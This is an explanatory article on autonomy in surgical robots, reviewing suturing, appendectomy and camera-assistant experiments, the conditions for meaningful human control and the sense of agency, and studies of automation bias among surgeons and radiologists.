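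Eight successes are too few to establish that a robot is reliable. A robot that failed on three gallbladders in ten would still complete eight in a row about 6% of the time (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06). Reliability is harder to achieve in long procedures, because every step is another chance to fail. If each of 17 steps succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 17 would succeed in about 84% of operations. SRT-H makes corrections to address this problem. Its developers argue that a robot should be able to recover from small mistakes, since nobody can eliminate them all.

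### Why sewing is harder than clipping

In *SutureBot*, Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025) say that SRT-H's tasks require less dexterity than suturing. Several of them also worked on SRT-H, so they are well placed to judge. In their own test, a da Vinci research robot had to pick up a needle, drive it through both sides of a wound in a practice pad, pull the thread through and tie a knot.

They trained four low-level policies on 1,890 demonstrations and gave each policy ten attempts. A person marked where the needle should enter and leave, and reset the scene whenever a task failed. The best policy, called ACT, inserted the needle an average of 1.5 mm from its target and completed three of the ten sutures from start to finish without help. The other three policies completed none, even though they were built on large models that had already learned from huge collections of other data. Haworth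 and colleagues then changed the conditions:

| Conditions for ACT | Needle picked up | Needle driven through | Thread pulled through | Knot tied | Whole suture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| New wound shapes | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Darker light, from the side | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
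| Different instruments | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Under the training conditions, the weak point was pulling the thread through rather than choosing the next task. Even when a person chose the instructions in place of the high-level policy, ACT completed only two sutures out of ten. With so few attempts, small differences in the table mean little, but the drop to zero in all three new conditions is a bad sign for surgery, where lighting, instruments and wounds vary.

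Hari and colleagues had more success with STITCH 2.0, a system assembled from engineered parts. It plans evenly spaced stitches, tracks the needle with two cameras and sweeps the thread out of the way before pulling the needle out. In 15 trials on a practice wound, it completed an average of 4.87 of six planned stitches and closed 74.4% of the wound. A single stitch succeeded 86.9% of the time. If stitches failed independently, six in a row would succeed only 43% of the time (0.869⁶).

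The researchers then allowed a person to help when the robot got stuck, for instance by untangling the thread or replacing a dropped needle. With one correction per trial, the system closed 87.8% of the wound. With up to two, it closed the whole wound in every trial.

The robot and its helper therefore achieved the perfect score together. Each stitch took the robot about 100 seconds, compared with the 5 to 10 seconds that Hari and colleagues give for a surgeon. A surgeon supervising six stitches would wait ten minutes, but could sew them by hand in a minute at most. The robot spent nearly two-thirds of its time locating the needle, so faster software could shorten the wait considerably. However, the wound was straight, raised and directly in front of the cameras, which were not an endoscope, so real wounds will be harder to stitch.

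### Operating on live rabbits

Learned policies have only recently been used in living animals. Yee and colleagues cite an earlier system, trained in simulation, that pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal. Their own robot cut tissue with an electrically heated instrument, which they believe no learned policy had done in a living animal before.

Several of the researchers belong to Rosota, a company in Seoul. The team fitted sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They then used two general-purpose robot arms to operate on four other rabbits. In each of these operations, the surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to indicate the current phase: approaching the appendix, lifting it, bringing in the cutting instrument or cutting. The surgeon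 could take back control at any time.

The robot removed the appendix in three of the four rabbits. It was in control for 34, 17 and 15 seconds, during which the surgeon did not touch the instruments. In the fourth rabbit, one arm was in an awkward position at the handover, and a safety program stopped it before the policy could act. The surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the following week with no visible abnormality.

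The surgeon had to supply the phase because the software's own estimate, made from the endoscope picture, matched the surgeon's on only 24.6% of control steps. The robot could carry out each movement but did not reliably recognize which one was due, the opposite of what Haworth and colleagues found with suturing. When an estimator trained on video of the demonstrations was used in simulation, the share of runs that reached the tissue safely and closed on it fell from 81% to 25%. Giving the robot a wrong phase was worse than giving it none, presumably because it then performed movements correctly but at the wrong time.

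Simulation also showed that close imitation of a surgeon does not guarantee safety. Yee and colleagues measured how accurately different versions of their policy predicted the surgeon's recorded movements, and how often each pushed the instrument's shaft more than 10 mm out of line with the port in the body wall. As they allowed training to alter more of the image-recognition network, prediction error fell slightly, from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs with a misalignment this large rose from 6% to 69%. The prediction test compares single movements with a recording, whereas when a robot operates, each movement starts from where its earlier errors have left the instrument.

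The rabbit result is more persuasive than one on dead tissue because the animals breathed and bled. But it comes from one run in each of four animals on a single day, and the robot worked for about a minute in total. The paper is a preprint that was still awaiting a conference decision.

### Holding the camera and the tissue

A robot can also assist the surgeon autonomously. According to the gastrointestinal review, operating the camera and exposing tissue are natural starting points for autonomy, because help with these tasks relieves the surgeon of routine work without replacing the surgeon's judgment.

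In *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 studies of robotic surgical assistants. About 69% concerned guiding the endoscope. Older systems mostly followed the tips of the instruments, while newer ones also account for the phase of the operation. In one study with ten participants, a camera that accounted for the phase reduced task time by about 25%. The rest of the studies covered assistants that handle tools, most often to pull on tissue. One system kept tissue taut while a person cut it, and completed 25 experiments on silicone without advance information about how stretchy the material was. Another detected blood and suctioned it away, which reduced the operator's workload.

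Of the 32 studies, 62% used artificial models of the body, 19% used simulation and 19% used tissue removed from the body. None used a living animal, although this may partly reflect the review's selection criteria. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested whether a robot can learn suture following, the assistant's job of managing the thread while a surgeon sews, and concluded that it is a feasible target.

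Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, have since used a camera assistant for whole operations in live pigs. They first tracked the eyes of senior surgeons during simulated operations and while they watched videos of real ones. The surgeons looked closely at the tips of scissors and clip appliers but much less at an instrument that was only holding tissue. When several places were bleeding, they looked at each in turn while the camera stayed still, whereas a camera that followed the busiest instrument would have swung back and forth.

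The resulting software recognizes the phase of the operation and which instrument is doing what to which tissue. It uses this to estimate where the surgeon is looking, and applies explicit rules to move the camera or keep it still. During a difficult dissection, it keeps the working instrument in the center of the view. While the surgeon is pulling bowel aside, it holds a wide view even if an instrument moves out of the picture.

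A surgeon with 27 years of experience removed a pig's kidney in 16.2 minutes. The software-controlled camera ran without intervention for 90.8% of that time, and people stepped in only to wipe the lens. A surgeon with five years of experience took 35.4 minutes and had to correct the camera four times, which reduced the time it ran without intervention to 76.6%. In one incident, gas or fluid had swollen the bowel until it looked like connective tissue, so the software misclassified it and moved the camera when it should not have.

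For comparison, the less experienced surgeon removed the same pig's other kidney with a human assistant holding the camera. The picture was steadier when the robot held it. But the comparison involved only one pig and one surgeon, so the difference could be due to the particular assistant or to one kidney being easier to remove than the other. The lower figure for the less experienced surgeon is also a concern, because unusual events led to most of the corrections, and surgeons most need a good view during those events.

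### Does this augment surgeons or replace them?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Gary Guthart of Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci, proposed the term "augmented dexterity" in 2024. It refers to robots that carry out parts of an operation under a surgeon's close supervision, with the surgeon ready to take over at any moment. Goldberg co-wrote *STITCH 2.0*, and both men co-wrote *MACAW* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which calls the term "a more palatable alternative" to "supervised autonomy", another name for the same arrangement.

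Hari and colleagues argue for automating tedious, repetitive work such as suturing because its quality varies widely between surgeons and fatigue increases errors. Uniform stitches could reduce infection and help tissue heal, and handing over routine tasks could relieve surgeons, who are in short supply. The surgeon's supervision is meant to keep the patient safe. These hopes are reasonable, but Intuitive has a commercial interest in them, and nobody has yet shown that wounds stitched by STITCH 2.0 heal better than those stitched by a surgeon.

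Chen and colleagues tested a robot on another task, removing dead tissue from a wound. On a model, their robot picked up fragments with a success rate of 93%, at 11 seconds each. Using both arms reduced the time to 7 seconds and the success rate to 92%. The fragments were loose pieces of foam rubber that stood out from the background. In a patient, dead tissue is attached and can look much like living tissue, so the test left out what may be the hardest part of the task.

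This choice of task illustrates the opposing argument that researchers should study surgeons before they automate anything. Otherwise they may automate what is easy for a robot instead of what is hard for a surgeon. The review by Colan and colleagues gives this concern some support. They excluded 41 of the 96 papers they read in full for not reporting on human factors, such as workload or how well people performed with the robot. Matching the robot's actions to surgeons' preferences was a challenge in 20 of the 32 studies they kept.

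Studying people can also change which part of a task the robot is given. In one simulated task from the review, a person and an AI program worked together, one gripping tissue while the other burned it with a cautery tool. Collisions were less frequent when the person gripped and the program cauterized, and people found cauterizing about twice as demanding as gripping. The eye-tracking by Gao and colleagues served a similar purpose.

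The two positions differ on what counts as augmenting the surgeon. For Goldberg and Guthart, a robot that sews by itself does so as long as the surgeon supervises closely and can take over. The other position starts from the surgeon's own work. Assistance augments surgeons only if they operate better with it, and a robot that sews while the surgeon watches has replaced the surgeon for that task. STITCH 2.0 therefore counts as augmenting only under Goldberg and Guthart's definition. The camera robot tested in pigs could count under both, although it replaces the person who would otherwise hold the camera.

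The second test is more useful because it requires a measurable benefit. Close supervision depends on the surgeon's behavior, and the experiments with STITCH 2.0 did not examine whether a surgeon can reliably supervise that closely. The helpers in those experiments stepped in after the robot was visibly stuck, when a delay would not have hurt anyone.

### No evidence from patients yet

None of these soft-tissue experiments involved a patient, so they can't show whether autonomy reduces complications or improves recovery. Colan and colleagues found that most autonomous assistants were still in preclinical development.

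Teleoperated robots have been used on patients far more than robots that work by themselves. Yee and colleagues cite Intuitive's figure of about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025. Chen and colleagues associate teleoperated robots with less bleeding and shorter hospital stays, but a surgeon controlled every movement in those operations, so the results don't apply to a robot that works by itself. News about robots in live surgery can make it unclear whether a surgeon was in control. UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery* describes a humanoid robot that helped remove a gallbladder while a surgeon controlled it remotely.

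Testing whether a robot is safe would take far more operations than any laboratory has carried out. Cutting the wrong tube during a gallbladder removal can injure the main bile duct, which is rare but serious. To be 95% confident that a robot causes this injury in fewer than one operation in 200, researchers would need about 600 operations in a row without one, and SRT-H has completed its phase of the operation on eight gallbladders.

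## What does it take for a surgeon to be in control?

Being in control of a robot can mean having the authority to decide what happens, the practical ability to change the outcome, or the feeling of being in control. In ordinary teleoperation the surgeon usually has all three, because they direct every movement, see the result and can stop at any time. When software guides or carries out movements, the surgeon can have one without the others.

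Suppose a robot is sewing by itself under a surgeon's supervision, and the needle will hit a small vessel before anyone can react. The surgeon has the authority to stop the robot but can't do so in time, and probably feels like a spectator. A medical student standing next to the emergency stop button has the ability to halt the robot in a second, but has no say in how the operation proceeds and no feeling of controlling it.

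A surgeon can also feel in control without being in control. For example, a trainee at a second console might not know that its hand controls are disconnected. If a senior surgeon announces each movement before making it, and the trainee's hands follow along, the instruments move as the trainee expects and the trainee may feel in control of them. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes an experiment with a similar illusion, in which people felt they controlled another person's movements when they heard instructions describing those movements beforehand.

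### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control means, roughly, that a person has the authority to decide and a real chance to use it. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 argued that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough if that person presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, without any other information.

Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, applied the idea to surgery. Robots have no moral duties and nobody can sensibly blame or punish them, so people must oversee them. For this oversight to be meaningful, the surgeon needs a way to override the robot, enough time to judge and act, enough information, and the competence to use it.

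Plain teleoperation meets these conditions by design. Motion scaling and tremor filtering only bring the instrument's movement closer to what the surgeon intended, and the surgeon can see whether they have.

A virtual boundary can oppose a movement that the surgeon is making on purpose, so Ficuciello and colleagues require that the surgeon can override it. They also distinguish boundaries that the surgeon has drawn from those that software generates. A surgeon has to check generated boundaries more often because machine learning involves statistical uncertainty. A spring-like wall and a firm limit with a quick release both meet the override condition, but either one gives the surgeon too little information if it is invisible.

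When a robot stitches autonomously, the surgeon chooses the task and then watches without touching the controls. Ficuciello and colleagues argue that watching STAR, which sews moving bowel, takes closer attention than watching ROBODOC, which mills rigid bone. The surgeon also has to judge whether STAR is adapting correctly to the bowel's movement.

The time condition can be tight. If a needle moves at 5 mm/s and a vessel lies 3 mm ahead, the surgeon has 0.6 seconds to see the problem, decide and stop the robot. If the robot slows to 1 mm/s near vessels, the surgeon has three seconds. The same stop button gives the surgeon a realistic chance to intervene only at the slower speed. A robot that is slow overall may still not meet the condition, because it may spend most of its time locating the needle, as STITCH 2.0 did.

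The competence condition causes a problem in microsurgery, where one reason to automate is to let less experienced surgeons join tiny vessels. If only highly experienced microsurgeons can tell when the robot is going wrong, the surgeons who would benefit most are the least able to supervise it. Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether training could solve this but leave the question open.

The information condition is harder to meet when a robot plans a whole step. Ficuciello and colleagues say the surgeon should understand the reasons for each proposed strategy, compare the options and decide in time. They suggest that future robots may need to explain their plans. This seems more than a surgeon needs for a plan that can be checked by eye. For example, a surgeon can see whether STAR has planned its stitches too far apart without knowing how the software calculated the gaps. But if software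 recommended cutting the artery before the duct because of results in earlier patients, the surgeon would need to know that reason to judge whether it applied to this patient.

SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, would only partly meet these conditions. A surgeon could read and correct its instructions, but it gave no reasons for them and did not wait for approval.

Ficuciello and colleagues also consider an exception. If an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) bursts, a robot might one day stabilize the patient faster than a surgeon could. They ask whether the robot should then act by default, with a brief chance for the surgeon to veto, or even act with no possibility of refusal. They call these questions speculative, and no robot had this power when they wrote. The benefit to the patient could justify giving up control in such a case, but a surgeon with only half a second to veto would have the authority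 to stop the robot without the ability to do so.

### How researchers measure the feeling of control

The sense of agency is psychologists' term for the experience of causing and controlling an action and its effects. One influential explanation, the comparator model, is that the brain predicts the result of a movement and compares the prediction with what happens. A surgeon who moves a hand to the left expects the instrument to go left. If the instrument lags or goes elsewhere, the sense of agency weakens.

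Wen and colleagues argue that drivers who lose their sense of agency over a partly automated car may disengage from driving and rely too much on the system. Surgeons might do the same, although evidence from driving can't establish that.

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much control they felt. But Wen and colleagues warn that people who notice several experimental conditions tend to give them different ratings, even if the feeling was the same. Many researchers therefore also measure intentional binding, which Patrick Haggard and colleagues described in 2002. People tend to judge a voluntary action and its effect to be closer together in time than they were. Suppose a tone sounds 250 milliseconds (ms) after someone presses a key. If the person perceives the key press 15 ms late and the tone 45 ms early, the interval seems to last 190 ms. In the early experiments,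 this shortening disappeared when the movement was involuntary, so researchers took a shorter perceived interval as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) tested 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory who had no particular expertise in flying. Each supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft blocked its path, the simulator gave a warning, and the supervised aircraft needed a new heading.

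At the lowest level of automation, the participant chose the heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to activate it. At the second level, software chose the heading. At the third, it also entered the heading, and the participant only pressed the button. At the fourth, the participant only watched. A message appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms after activation to show whether the conflict was resolved, and participants estimated the delay. They completed nine trials at each level and then rated how strongly they felt they had caused the maneuver.

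With each step up in automation, participants judged the delay to be longer and rated their own role lower. The two measures had an average correlation of −0.84. Automation had no significant effect on time estimates at the shortest delay.

Participants pressed the same button at the first three levels, but their sense of agency fell as software took over the work before the press. This supports the objection to the fire button, since pressing "approve" did not feel the same as working out what to approve. However, the sample was small, and participants had less to do at the higher levels, which might by itself have changed how long the delay seemed.

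Endo, Fröhner and colleagues studied physical guidance in *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction* (2020). Twenty-two people moved a handle to whichever of three targets lit up. In one set of trials the handle pushed them toward the correct target, in another toward a wrong one, and in a third it did not push. The push lasted 300 ms and peaked at 10 N. The on-screen cursor followed the hand after a delay of 300, 500 or 700 ms, which participants had to estimate. Each person completed 135 trials per condition.

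| Guiding force | Rated agency (0 to 1) | Average underestimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 56 ms |
| Toward the correct target | 0.68 | 78 ms |
| Toward a wrong target | 0.56 | 47 ms |

In an experiment by Endo and colleagues, people reported the most agency when they moved a handle without help. They reported more agency with correct help than with wrong help, although they contributed slightly less of the force that moved the handle (77% compared with 80%). Endo and colleagues emphasize this result, but the difference in ratings narrowly missed significance. Only the difference between no help and wrong help was clearly significant. The time estimates were most favorable to correct help, but the type of force had no significant overall effect on them. The experiment suggests that good help preserves more agency than bad help, but not that it gives people more agency than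 they have without help.

The two results are compatible because Berberian's software took over decisions, while Endo's device helped or hindered a movement whose goal the person already knew. According to Wen and colleagues, people feel a strong sense of agency when they achieve what they intended, even if the details of the movement differ from what they predicted. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes research in which control over detailed movements no longer affected the sense of agency once people controlled the goal. A surgeon who decides where a stitch goes might therefore still feel in control while the robot steadies the needle.

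But control over the goal is probably not enough by itself. In Berberian and colleagues' experiment, software chose the heading at both the second and third levels, but participants' sense of agency was lower at the third, where the only change was that they no longer entered the heading themselves.

### Does intentional binding really measure agency?

*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) casts doubt on the measure when the partner is a computer. Woolford and Suzuki recruited 46 students in 23 pairs. Each student used a force-feedback device to move a cursor and press one of two virtual buttons, which set off a tone 300, 500 or 700 ms later. The students did this alone, with the other student or with a computer. In the shared conditions, the cursor was midway between the two partners' positions. The computer picked a button at random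 and pulled the student's hand through the motion of pressing it.

On a scale from −3 to +3, the average agency rating was 2.57 alone, 0.24 with another student and −2.24 with the computer. The students' estimates of the delay, however, did not differ significantly. Averaged over the three delays, they were 495 ms alone, 518 ms with another student and 488 ms with the computer, compared with a true average of 500 ms. If binding measured agency, the delay should have seemed much longer with the computer than alone.

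Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how predictably an effect follows a movement. The computer moved smoothly and regularly, so students could tell when the button would go down even though they had little influence over it. By the same reasoning, a smooth surgical robot could produce strong binding in a surgeon who has almost no control.

One limit of this result is that students in both shared conditions overestimated short delays and underestimated long ones, which could have hidden a difference in the averages. Within the human pairs, binding was stronger among students who felt they had pressed the button intentionally. Predictability also doesn't easily explain the findings of Berberian and colleagues, whose participants pressed the button themselves at three of the four levels. Binding may still be informative alongside ratings, but researchers can't use it alone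 to show that someone feels in control of a machine.

### How much help do people choose?

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 participants steered a robot arm toward objects with a joystick, while software combined their input with a command to move straight to the object. The participants set the amount of help themselves.

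The researchers first set the robot's share of control at levels from 0 to 100%. As the robot's share increased, the arm took a shorter path but people reported less agency. The robot always had the right goal, so this is further evidence that a shared goal does not fully preserve the sense of agency.

Participants then picked up a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee, and could use a dial to change the robot's share of control at any time. The average setting was at or close to half in 53.6% of the 192 trials, around full robot control in 20.3%, and at zero in 4.7%. But the dial started at half in every trial, and participants didn't change it during two-thirds of them, so many may have accepted the default. Collier and colleagues suspect that using the dial while steering took too much mental effort. That would be an even bigger problem for a surgeon whose hands and feet are already busy.

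They also propose monitoring part of the sense of agency, without interrupting the person, by measuring the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the robot moves. If the person's and robot's commands are equally strong and at right angles, a robot share of 50% turns the movement 45° away from the person's command, and a share of 20% turns it 14° away. A surgical robot that blends commands could calculate this angle continuously. However, in an experiment where larger angles went with lower agency, the robot's share affected both, so measuring the angle may add little to knowing the share.

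*Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey of 21 people about household robots, found that the riskier a task seemed, the more people wanted to keep their sense of agency. Having a third party program or operate the robot reduced that sense more than the robot's autonomy did. Surgeons might likewise feel less in control of a boundary that a manufacturer set than of one they drew themselves, but a small survey about household robots can't show that.

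### Few studies of surgeons

No published experiment appears to have measured intentional binding in surgeons working with an assisting or autonomous robot. The closest direct evidence is an interview study, *Human–robot collaboration in surgery at the nexus of knowledge, agency, and ownership*. Most of the robotic-surgery staff interviewed saw the robot as the surgeon's avatar, not as a member of the team, and attributed both success and failure to the surgeon. Their robot copied the surgeon's hand movements, so their answers may not apply to one that moves on its own.

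Most research on surgical assistants has not measured whether users feel in control. The studies that Colan and colleagues reviewed report workload, confidence and ease of use. In one, users were most confident when the camera moved autonomously, but people can be confident in a machine without feeling that they control it. Varga and colleagues did ask about control in their wire-tracing test, but guidance made no significant difference to the answers.

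*NeuroClick* (2026) tested a device that lets neurosurgeons control a microscope by clicking their teeth. Participants rated their autonomy higher with the device than when they asked a team member to move the microscope, but asking was faster. They valued direct control most when help was not immediately available or they needed to adjust the microscope often. The helper was a person, so the study can't show how surgeons would feel about delegating to a robot.

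### Designing for control

These findings and the conditions for meaningful control suggest several design rules, though nobody has tested them together in surgery. One is that the surgeon should set the goal instead of only approving it. For Haworth and colleagues' robot, a person marked where the needle should enter and leave. A surgeon who does this has made the most important decision about the stitch before the robot moves.

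The robot's help should also be predictable. A push in an unexpected direction weakens the surgeon's sense of agency and leaves less time to respond. But predictability can also make people comfortable with a robot they do not control, as the students' smooth computer partner suggests, so the surgeon must actually be able to intervene.

To intervene in time, the surgeon has to know what the robot is about to do. A robot that generates its movements slightly ahead of time, as SRT-H does, could in principle draw its planned path on the screen before following it. If the robot then waited, the surgeon would have time to object before the instrument reached the tissue.

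A surgeon should be able to override the robot at any moment with one simple action. People in other fields seem to value this too. In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026), a study with 27 complete responses, participants reacted most positively to automation they could understand and reverse. But some surgical actions are irreversible. A surgeon can take out a bad stitch but can't undo a cut through the bile duct, so it makes sense for a robot to ask for approval before cutting but not before every stitch. If it asked too often, the surgeon might start approving without looking.

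Designers should test separately whether surgeons can intervene and whether they feel in control. Questionnaires can measure how in control surgeons feel, but to measure their ability to intervene, researchers would have to make a robot err in a simulator and count how often surgeons stop it in time.

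## Do surgeons notice when the AI is wrong?

In a 2026 experiment, surgeons looked at images from robotic gallbladder removals and accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions about where to cut, although they could reject any of them. The experiment was small and artificial, but studies of doctors who read scans, tissue slides and heart traces have found the same tendency, and it has proved hard to prevent.

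### Wrong advice and misleading silence

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its silence, despite available evidence to the contrary. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes two resulting errors: following incorrect advice (commission) and failing to act because no prompt appeared (omission).

A surgeon makes the first error if an overlay wrongly marks part of the bile duct in green as a safe zone and the surgeon cuts there despite being able to see the duct. The second error can happen when software that usually outlines the ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney, fails to do so. The surgeon notices a tube that might be the ureter but carries on because the software hasn't outlined it.

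Errors of omission are easy to overlook because nothing appears on the screen to question. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal article on automated decisions, describes an experiment in which doctors sorted mammograms (breast X-rays) with a computer's help. When the computer failed to mark an abnormality, a significant number of doctors also failed to act on it. Some took the lack of a mark on an ambiguous mammogram as reassurance that the woman needed no further examination.

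Following an AI's advice can prevent many more errors than it causes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians assessed 200 knee-ligament cases with and without AI. With AI, their average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, so errors fell from 12.8 to 3.6 per 100 cases. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors, or about 1.6 per 100 cases.

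Whether trust is justified depends on what the surgeon could have known at the time. If an overlay has been accurate on many similar patients and nothing in view contradicts it, a surgeon who follows it has acted reasonably, even if it turns out to be wrong. It is not reasonable to follow the overlay when the duct is plainly visible under the green area.

Doctors can also trust a machine too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomized trial in which physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. A remedy that only makes doctors more suspicious could therefore reduce how much patients benefit from good advice.

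### Nineteen surgeons and a mock AI

Morais, Filicori and colleagues published the gallbladder experiment in *Surgical Endoscopy*. According to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a newsletter summary of the paper, 19 surgeons took part in two phases, using 20 still frames from robotic operations. The overlays suggesting where to cut were mock-ups, not the output of real software.

The surgeons accepted 60.6% of the wrong suggestions and 76.9% of the correct ones, and made the right choice 65.4% of the time overall. Together, these percentages imply that there were about 160 correct suggestions, which gives the following approximate counts:

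| Suggestion | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (71) | 43 | 28 |
| Correct (about 160) | about 123 | about 37 |

The surgeons could tell correct suggestions from wrong ones to some extent, since they accepted the correct ones more often. But they would have been right slightly more often, about 69% of the time, if they had accepted every suggestion. This comparison is a little unfair to them because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Rejecting a correct suggestion may waste a minute, while accepting a wrong one could lead a surgeon to cut the bile duct.

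At these rates, if 10 of 100 suggestions were wrong, the surgeons would accept about 6 of the wrong ones and about 69 of the 90 correct ones. They would reject about 4 wrong suggestions and 21 correct ones. About 8% of the 75 suggestions they accepted would be wrong, compared with 10% of the original 100.

The acceptance rate is uncertain because it is based on only 71 wrong suggestions. A simple calculation of sampling error gives a range of about 49% to 72%, and the real range is wider because each surgeon judged several images.

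A high acceptance rate also doesn't prove automation bias, since a surgeon might have chosen the same wrong place without the overlay. A stricter measure counts only the correct judgments that people abandon for wrong advice. Aubreville (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this measure with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images once independently and once with AI. The rate of automation bias was 7%. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a similar figure, 6% of cases, from a study of a computerized diagnostic system.

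These rates can't be compared directly with the 60.6%. The 6% is a share of all cases, including those where the advice was right, while the 60.6% is a share of the wrong suggestions only. In the example above, the surgeons also accepted about 6 wrong suggestions per 100, though they might have made some of those choices without the AI.

### From still images to a real operation

A surgeon looking at a still frame can't pull on the tissue, move the camera or wait for a better view. In an operation, any of these might reveal that an overlay is in the wrong place. But an operation also brings time pressure and a high workload, and *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation* lists both among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. The acceptance rate during surgery could therefore be lower or higher than in the experiment.

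The study is also limited by its use of a mock AI, because the researchers chose its errors and real software might make errors that are easier or harder to spot. Nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, which should have given the surgeons reason to be suspicious. They might check a product less carefully if it made one error in a hundred. In *The digital scalpel*, O'Keeffe (2026) warns of this "automation complacency", in which people who trust a reliable system become less able to detect its failures.

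Real systems may also make errors when surgeons most need help. O'Keeffe reviews software that assesses the "critical view of safety", the clear view of the duct and artery that a surgeon should have before cutting either. In one series of planned gallbladder removals, the software agreed with expert assessors in every case. But most such evidence comes from single hospitals and from gallbladders with little inflammation. Inflammation and scarring lead to most bile duct injuries, and developers have tested the software least on those cases. A surgeon might see it perform well in dozens of easy operations and learn to trust it before the first difficult one.

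Some recent studies have used moving video and real software. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons watched recordings of real injuries with or without overlays from software called EUREKA. On one video, surgeons recognized the injury 6.7 percentage points more often with the overlay, but the confidence interval ran from 7.4 points lower to 20.8 points higher. Among surgeons with a certificate in keyhole surgery, 70.4% recognized the injury with the overlay and 84.6% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper speculates that overlays may sometimes distract experienced surgeons.

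The same study found no increase in false reports of injury with the overlay. That is mildly reassuring, but the viewers could not act on what they saw. The study also tested whether an overlay helps people notice an injury, not whether they notice when the overlay is wrong.

A randomized trial in patients could come closer. BiotechHunter's copy of the trial's registration, *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, lists a planned enrollment of 70 and a completion date of July 2026. During live gallbladder removals, one AI model colors safe zones green and unsafe zones red, while another gives written feedback on the critical view of safety. The trial can reveal over-reliance only if the researchers also record when the overlays were wrong and what the surgeons did next.

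### Do experience and training protect against it?

In a 2023 study that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues tested the effect of experience. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram had a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

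| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was correct | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*A health-conformant reading* concludes from such a comparison of experience levels that radiologists are prone to automation bias "irrespective of experience level". No group was immune, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct grade more than twice as often as the least experienced. The three groups performed almost equally well with good suggestions, so a hospital that checked only overall accuracy while the AI was working correctly could miss the difference.

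In both the mammography and gallbladder experiments, people often failed to correct wrong advice, but the percentages are not directly comparable. Radiologists chose among several grades, so they could be wrong without choosing the suggested one, while surgeons accepted or rejected a single proposal. Sánchez notes that the evidence of harm from AI advice comes from smaller or non-randomized studies, which can't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

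Aubreville also found that pathologists who were more experienced, or more confident in their own ability, depended less on the AI. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors more severe. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Feeling confident is therefore a poor guide to whether someone is relying on the AI too much, and the confident majority in the survey by Badaloni and colleagues may not be the surgeons best able to notice a tool's errors.

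Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had already been trained in AI literacy, meaning how such systems work and how they fail. The training did not eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it. Finding out would require a comparison with untrained physicians.

Doctors who know that an AI can be wrong may still fail to notice when it is. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians read cases about critically ill neurological patients, with AI advice attached. When the researchers steered the advice toward a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. The study had not been peer reviewed, and an error designed to mislead is probably harder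 to spot than most accidental ones.

### Has AI guidance misled surgeons in real operations?

Automation bias also occurs in everyday medicine, outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from a heart trace. In 10% of cases this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. A doctor reading a heart trace usually has time to look again, but a surgeon in the middle of a cut may not.

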